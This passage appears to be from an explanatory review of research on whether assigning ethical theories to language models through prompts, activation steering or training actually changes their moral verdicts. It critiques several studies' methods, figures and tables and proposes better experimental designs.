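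The results for assigned theories are also averages over all five. If the verdicts under one theory had matched the labels 61% of the time and those under each of the other four 51.5%, the average would still be 53.4%. The individual verdicts would settle these questions, but Huang and colleagues have not released them for this experiment.

Accuracy didn't fall in the free-form replies, which makes it less likely that it fell elsewhere because the models applied their theories well. Applying a theory well could lower accuracy, since a strict utilitarian should sometimes disagree with the ordinary moral judgments behind many of the labels, but it should have done so in the free-form replies too.

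Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, also measured accuracy. They first tested two models with 32 prompts, each of which combined one of four lists of human values with one of eight ethical theories. The most accurate combination was care ethics with Schwartz's value system, a list from psychology of ten basic values such as security and benevolence. They then tested this combination on 12 open models and four sets of moral questions. The table shows the average improvement over a prompt that asked only for a verdict.

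| Prompt | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reason before answering | 3.6 points |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 points |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 points |

Prompting with care ethics and a list of values worked barely better than plain reasoning. The first-principles prompt, which assigned no ethical theory, did better. Since every theory came with a list of values, the experiment can't isolate the theory's effect.

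Chakraborty and colleagues give one example of a changed verdict. Llama 3.1 8B answered a scenario wrongly under the two simplest prompts and correctly under the care ethics prompt. But it also answered correctly when told to reason from first principles, so the correction didn't require an ethical theory.

### Verdicts under five theories

The best count of changed verdicts comes from the work of building *OMIT the Action*, a benchmark that measures omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when that leads to opposite outcomes. To find suitable dilemmas, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each candidate as a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, an Aristotelian virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist.

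Each dilemma had two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver says to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver steps in. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should tell the friend to go ahead in the first version and not interfere in the second. Someone who does nothing in both leaves the deer suffering in the first and lets it die in the second.

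In 256 of the 657 dilemmas (39%), GPT-4.1 mini gave the same pair of answers under all five theories. In 218 (33%), at least two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. In the remaining 183, the answers varied with the theory, but no two theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. The next table shows which pairs of theories disagreed most often, and a dilemma can count toward more than one pair.

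| Theories that favored opposite outcomes | Dilemmas | Share of all 657 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 166 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism and care ethics | 128 | 19% |
| Utilitarianism and virtue ethics | 114 | 17% |
| Utilitarianism and contractualism | 84 | 13% |
| Deontology and care ethics | 75 | 11% |
| Virtue ethics and care ethics | 53 | 8% |
| Care ethics and contractualism | 48 | 7% |
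| Deontology and contractualism | 46 | 7% |
| Deontology and virtue ethics | 30 | 5% |
| Virtue ethics and contractualism | 12 | 2% |

Assigning a model an ethical theory can change what it recommends. The four pairs of theories that disagreed most all included utilitarianism, but utilitarianism and deontology consistently favored opposite outcomes in only a quarter of the dilemmas. The share would probably be lower for everyday questions, because these dilemmas came from a collection of deliberately ambiguous ones.

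The changes did not come from written reasoning, because GPT-4.1 mini had to answer "yes" or "no" before it justified the answer.

Some of the instructions also came close to specifying a verdict. The care ethicist, for example, had to put the needs of vulnerable people ahead of abstract or distant concerns. If only one option helps a vulnerable person, following that instruction leaves little choice but to pick that option. A model could do so without weighing anything a care ethicist would recognize as a relationship.

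### Different wording for the same theory

Some of these differences might come from the wording of the instructions rather than the theories. Researchers could test this by giving the model several differently worded descriptions of the same theory and counting how often the verdict changed. *OMIT the Action* used only one description of each theory.

*Incoherent by Design?* varied the wording within each theory without naming the theories. For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote three questions in the spirit of each theory. In one scenario, a woman with dementia asks every morning where her dead husband is, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. One deontological question stresses the duty to tell the truth, while another stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person.

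The study's published rates for its three small models imply 9 contradictions in 36 pairs of answers for deontology (25%), 7 in 36 for utilitarianism (19%) and 3 in 36 for virtue ethics (8%). The study gives higher overall averages for utilitarianism (22%) and virtue ethics (about 14%) than its individual entries support. The headline rate of 78% comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted.

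These contradictions do not necessarily mean that the verdict changed. Llama first wrote that the right choice depended on motivations and consequences, then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm, and neither answer condemned the lie. The researchers counted the two answers as a contradiction because the first describes a situation and the second an obligation.

The first answer also suggests that Llama hadn't adopted the intended theory. Asked about the universal duty to tell the truth, it called the lie a justifiable act of compassion and appealed to consequences. If an instruction doesn't change the reasoning, an unchanged verdict is no evidence about the theory's effect. Explicit instructions are less likely to fail this way, as Huang and colleagues showed when they checked their judge.

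### Reading theories from activations

Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal computations instead of changing the prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to predict something about the text. If it predicts well, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

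Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose lists each contain 8,192 numbers. Using the activations at the end of a reasoning step, the probe had to predict how the judge had divided its 100 points among the five theories. They measured the error as KL divergence:

KL divergence = y₁ ln(y₁/ŷ₁) + y₂ ln(y₂/ŷ₂) + … + y₅ ln(y₅/ŷ₅)

Here y is the share of points the judge gave a theory and ŷ is the share the probe predicted. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the judge split the points 35/25/20/10/10, predicting an even split would score about 0.11.

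| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer, out of 81 | 63 | 17 |
| Error at the best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Error from knowing only the step number | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Layers within 0.005 of the lowest error | 26 | 14 |

Probes could predict the mix of theories from many layers, but their error was only 17–22% lower than that of guesses based on the step number.

A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information to choose a verdict. Suppose the model writes, in one step of its reasoning, that a discount would leave less money for staff. The activations at that step will contain information about money and staff, which a probe can use to predict points for utilitarianism. The probe's success shows that the model represents what it has just written, which it would do even if its reasoning had no influence on its verdict.

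### Steering toward steadier reasoning

Steering tests influence more directly by altering the activations while a model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The list v gives the direction of the change, and α gives its strength. To steer toward utilitarianism, researchers might calculate v by subtracting the average activations for deontological texts from the average for utilitarian ones.

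Huang and colleagues instead subtracted the average activations of traces that switched theories from those of traces that kept to one. Their v should move a model toward keeping to one theory, whichever it is, so the experiment can't show what happens to a verdict when one theory replaces another.

Huang and colleagues measured how much more accurate the steady traces were than the switching ones, before and after steering. In Qwen, the difference grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, it fell from 1.3 points to −0.2. They conclude that steering affects the relationship between consistency and accuracy, but not in a predictable direction.

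Even that conclusion may be too strong. With about 200 steady traces and 300 switching ones per model, each of these differences has a standard error of roughly 4.5 points. A net change of three or four verdicts among Llama's steady traces would produce its 1.5-point shift. The steered models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, while the unsteered ones did not, so the compression may have changed some verdicts.

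The probes also didn't reliably show where steering would work. Huang and colleagues added v to stored activations at 14 layers in each model and used the probes to estimate how much this reduced switching. The estimated reduction was largest at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers where the theories were easiest to read. The models wrote no new text in this test, so the estimates don't show which layers would matter most in practice.

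### Steering between deontology and utilitarianism

*Where Paths Split* comes closer to the experiment the question calls for, because it steers models toward one theory or the other. The researchers looked for places where components that respond to both theories pass information to separate components for each. To favor utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared components to those associated only with deontology. To favor deontology, they blocked the signal to those associated only with utilitarianism.

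Three small models responded to 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each response gave a verdict on the narrator's behavior and then named one of the two theories. The table shows the share of usable responses that named utilitarianism.

| Model | No steering | Steered toward utilitarianism | Steered toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61% | 84% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 60% | 14% |
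| Yi-1.5-6B | 59% | 91% | 14% |

Steering had a large effect on the stated theory, but not always in the intended direction. Steering Vicuna toward utilitarianism made it name utilitarianism less often. The researchers call this a milder response, although the share fell by 22 percentage points.

A second method lets the user request a particular balance. It finds one direction in the activations for each theory, measures how far the activations point in each, and makes the smallest change that satisfies this equation:

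deontology score − utilitarianism score = ln(requested deontology share / requested utilitarianism share)

For an 80% utilitarian balance, the right-hand side is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. With this method, Llama's average probability of naming utilitarianism stayed within five percentage points of every target share. Writing the desired weights in the prompt was much less precise. A prompt specifying 80% utilitarianism produced a probability of 99%. But prompts specifying 100% or 0% produced almost exactly those probabilities, so researchers who only want a model to name one theory may not need steering.

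Llama and Vicuna usually gave reasons that matched the ethical theory they named. Human raters read 100 responses from each model and judged that the reasons matched the theory in 81% of Llama's responses and 85% of Vicuna's.

The study doesn't report how steering affected the verdicts. The researchers explain that the decision points they looked for inside the model determine the perspective of a response, not its verdict of right or wrong. But every response included a verdict, so they could count how many changed from acceptable to unacceptable or back. If few changed while the share of responses naming utilitarianism moved between 84% and 18%, a model could evidently justify the same verdict with either theory. If many changed, steering would have affected something that contributes to both the theory and the verdict.

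Even then, the written reason couldn't have caused the change, because the verdict came first. Having the model write its reason first wouldn't fully solve this, since the steering would still be active when the model reached its verdict. The researchers would need to steer the model while it wrote its reason, then switch the steering off before it decided.

In a further test, the steered Llama had to choose which of two principles should generally take priority: never violating individual rights or duties, or maximizing overall welfare. Neither option named a theory. Llama chose welfare every time when the requested utilitarian share was 100% and never when it was 0%, so steering does more than make a particular word likely. But agreeing with a general principle is easier than applying it, and the test didn't involve an actual case.

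### Training on arguments from five theories

Training changes a model's weights, so its effects persist after the instructions are removed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*. They used a logic program to check that a character in each dilemma could fulfil either of two duties but not both, so the model couldn't resolve it with a compromise.

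The model argued each dilemma under five theories: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments it judged better, with no check on whether their verdicts were right.

Afterwards, the researchers compared the trained model with the original on separate benchmarks.

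| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options were reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with the narrator from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model hedged less, but it was about as likely as before to side with whoever told the story, and slightly worse at identifying the moral of a fable. A model can therefore sound more certain and give steadier answers while its moral judgment stays the same or declines. Four suitable examples in the prompt stabilized the original model's verdicts even more than training did, reducing the 14.3% to 2.1%, but they also led it to accept the user's framing in 29% of cases.

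Training seems to have taught the model one style of argument for every theory. Words such as "must" and "should" became more common, while explanations and concessions became less common. Of the stylistic features measured, 86% changed in the same direction under all five theories. Under Kantian prompts, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000 between the model's first and second pass through the dilemmas. One might have expected it to rise if the model had been learning to reason more like Kant. However, the model's answers also became much longer during training, so the added text may simply have diluted the Kantian terms.

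The researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. This concern is reasonable because the model learns to defend any assigned theory in the same confident voice, but they did not test whether the theory changed the verdict. Their data would allow such a test, since each dilemma contains two incompatible duties. Someone could record which duty prevailed under each theory and count how often the verdict differed between theories. Comparing the counts from early and late in training would show whether the assigned theory affected the verdict less as the style became more uniform.

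### Instructed and spontaneous theories

GPT-4.1 mini changes its recommendation when it is assigned a different theory. This shows that the model can follow an assigned theory, but not that a theory appearing unprompted in its answer influenced the verdict. Similarly, a law student will argue for conviction or acquittal depending on the side she is assigned, which tells us little about how she would decide as a juror.

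An instruction also gives a model information it wouldn't otherwise have. A model told to be a utilitarian may choose to turn the trolley because utilitarians usually do, and then add a suitable reason. Without the instruction, it might make the same choice because most people approve of it, and then write the same reason. The two texts could be identical even though the word "utilitarian" influenced only the first verdict.

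One part of *OMIT the Action* comes closer to testing spontaneous reasons, because eight models had to choose their own general moral principle, state it in one sentence, and then apply it to the dilemma. On average, this reduced the tendency to choose inaction in both versions of the dilemma and made models more likely to favor the same outcome in each. When models instead committed to a tentative answer before considering the opposite view, that tendency increased. The researchers suggest that an early answer can lead a model to rationalize inaction.

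The experiment provides some evidence that reasons written before a verdict can affect it. But ordinary step-by-step reasoning also reduced the bias, so stating a principle may not have been necessary. Both methods made some models more likely to intervene in both versions, which is just as inconsistent as never intervening. The experiment didn't vary the principle, so it can't show whether appealing to a duty would have led to a different verdict than appealing to welfare.

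Huang and colleagues tried to persuade models with particular reasons, and the models often reported a changed judgment after being given invented statistics about welfare. But those statistics were new information about the case. A deontologist who gives some weight to consequences might also reconsider after learning that an act would harm far more people than expected.

A better test would change the reasons in a model's own trace while keeping the facts the same. Researchers could give an open-weight model the doctor's dilemma without naming a theory, stop it before it reached a conclusion, and replace its main consideration with one of these:

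| | Favors warning the partner | Favors keeping the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The patient may injure him badly. | Other patients may stop confiding in their doctors. |
| Duties | She has a duty to protect people from violence. | She has promised her patient confidentiality. |

The model would then finish the trace and give its verdict. If the verdict changed between the columns, the model's written reasons would have influenced it. But the influence might not come from ethical theory, since the model could just be choosing whichever option its last reason favored.

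To test the theory itself, the researchers would include one reason from each theory, with the two reasons supporting opposite verdicts. In one version, outcomes would favor warning the partner and duty would favor silence. The other version would reverse this. A model that gave priority to outcomes would warn the partner in the first version and keep the secret in the second. The researchers would need many dilemmas and several wordings of each reason, because a single result could occur just because one reason was stronger than the other. They would also need to vary the order of the reasons, in case the model favored whichever came last.
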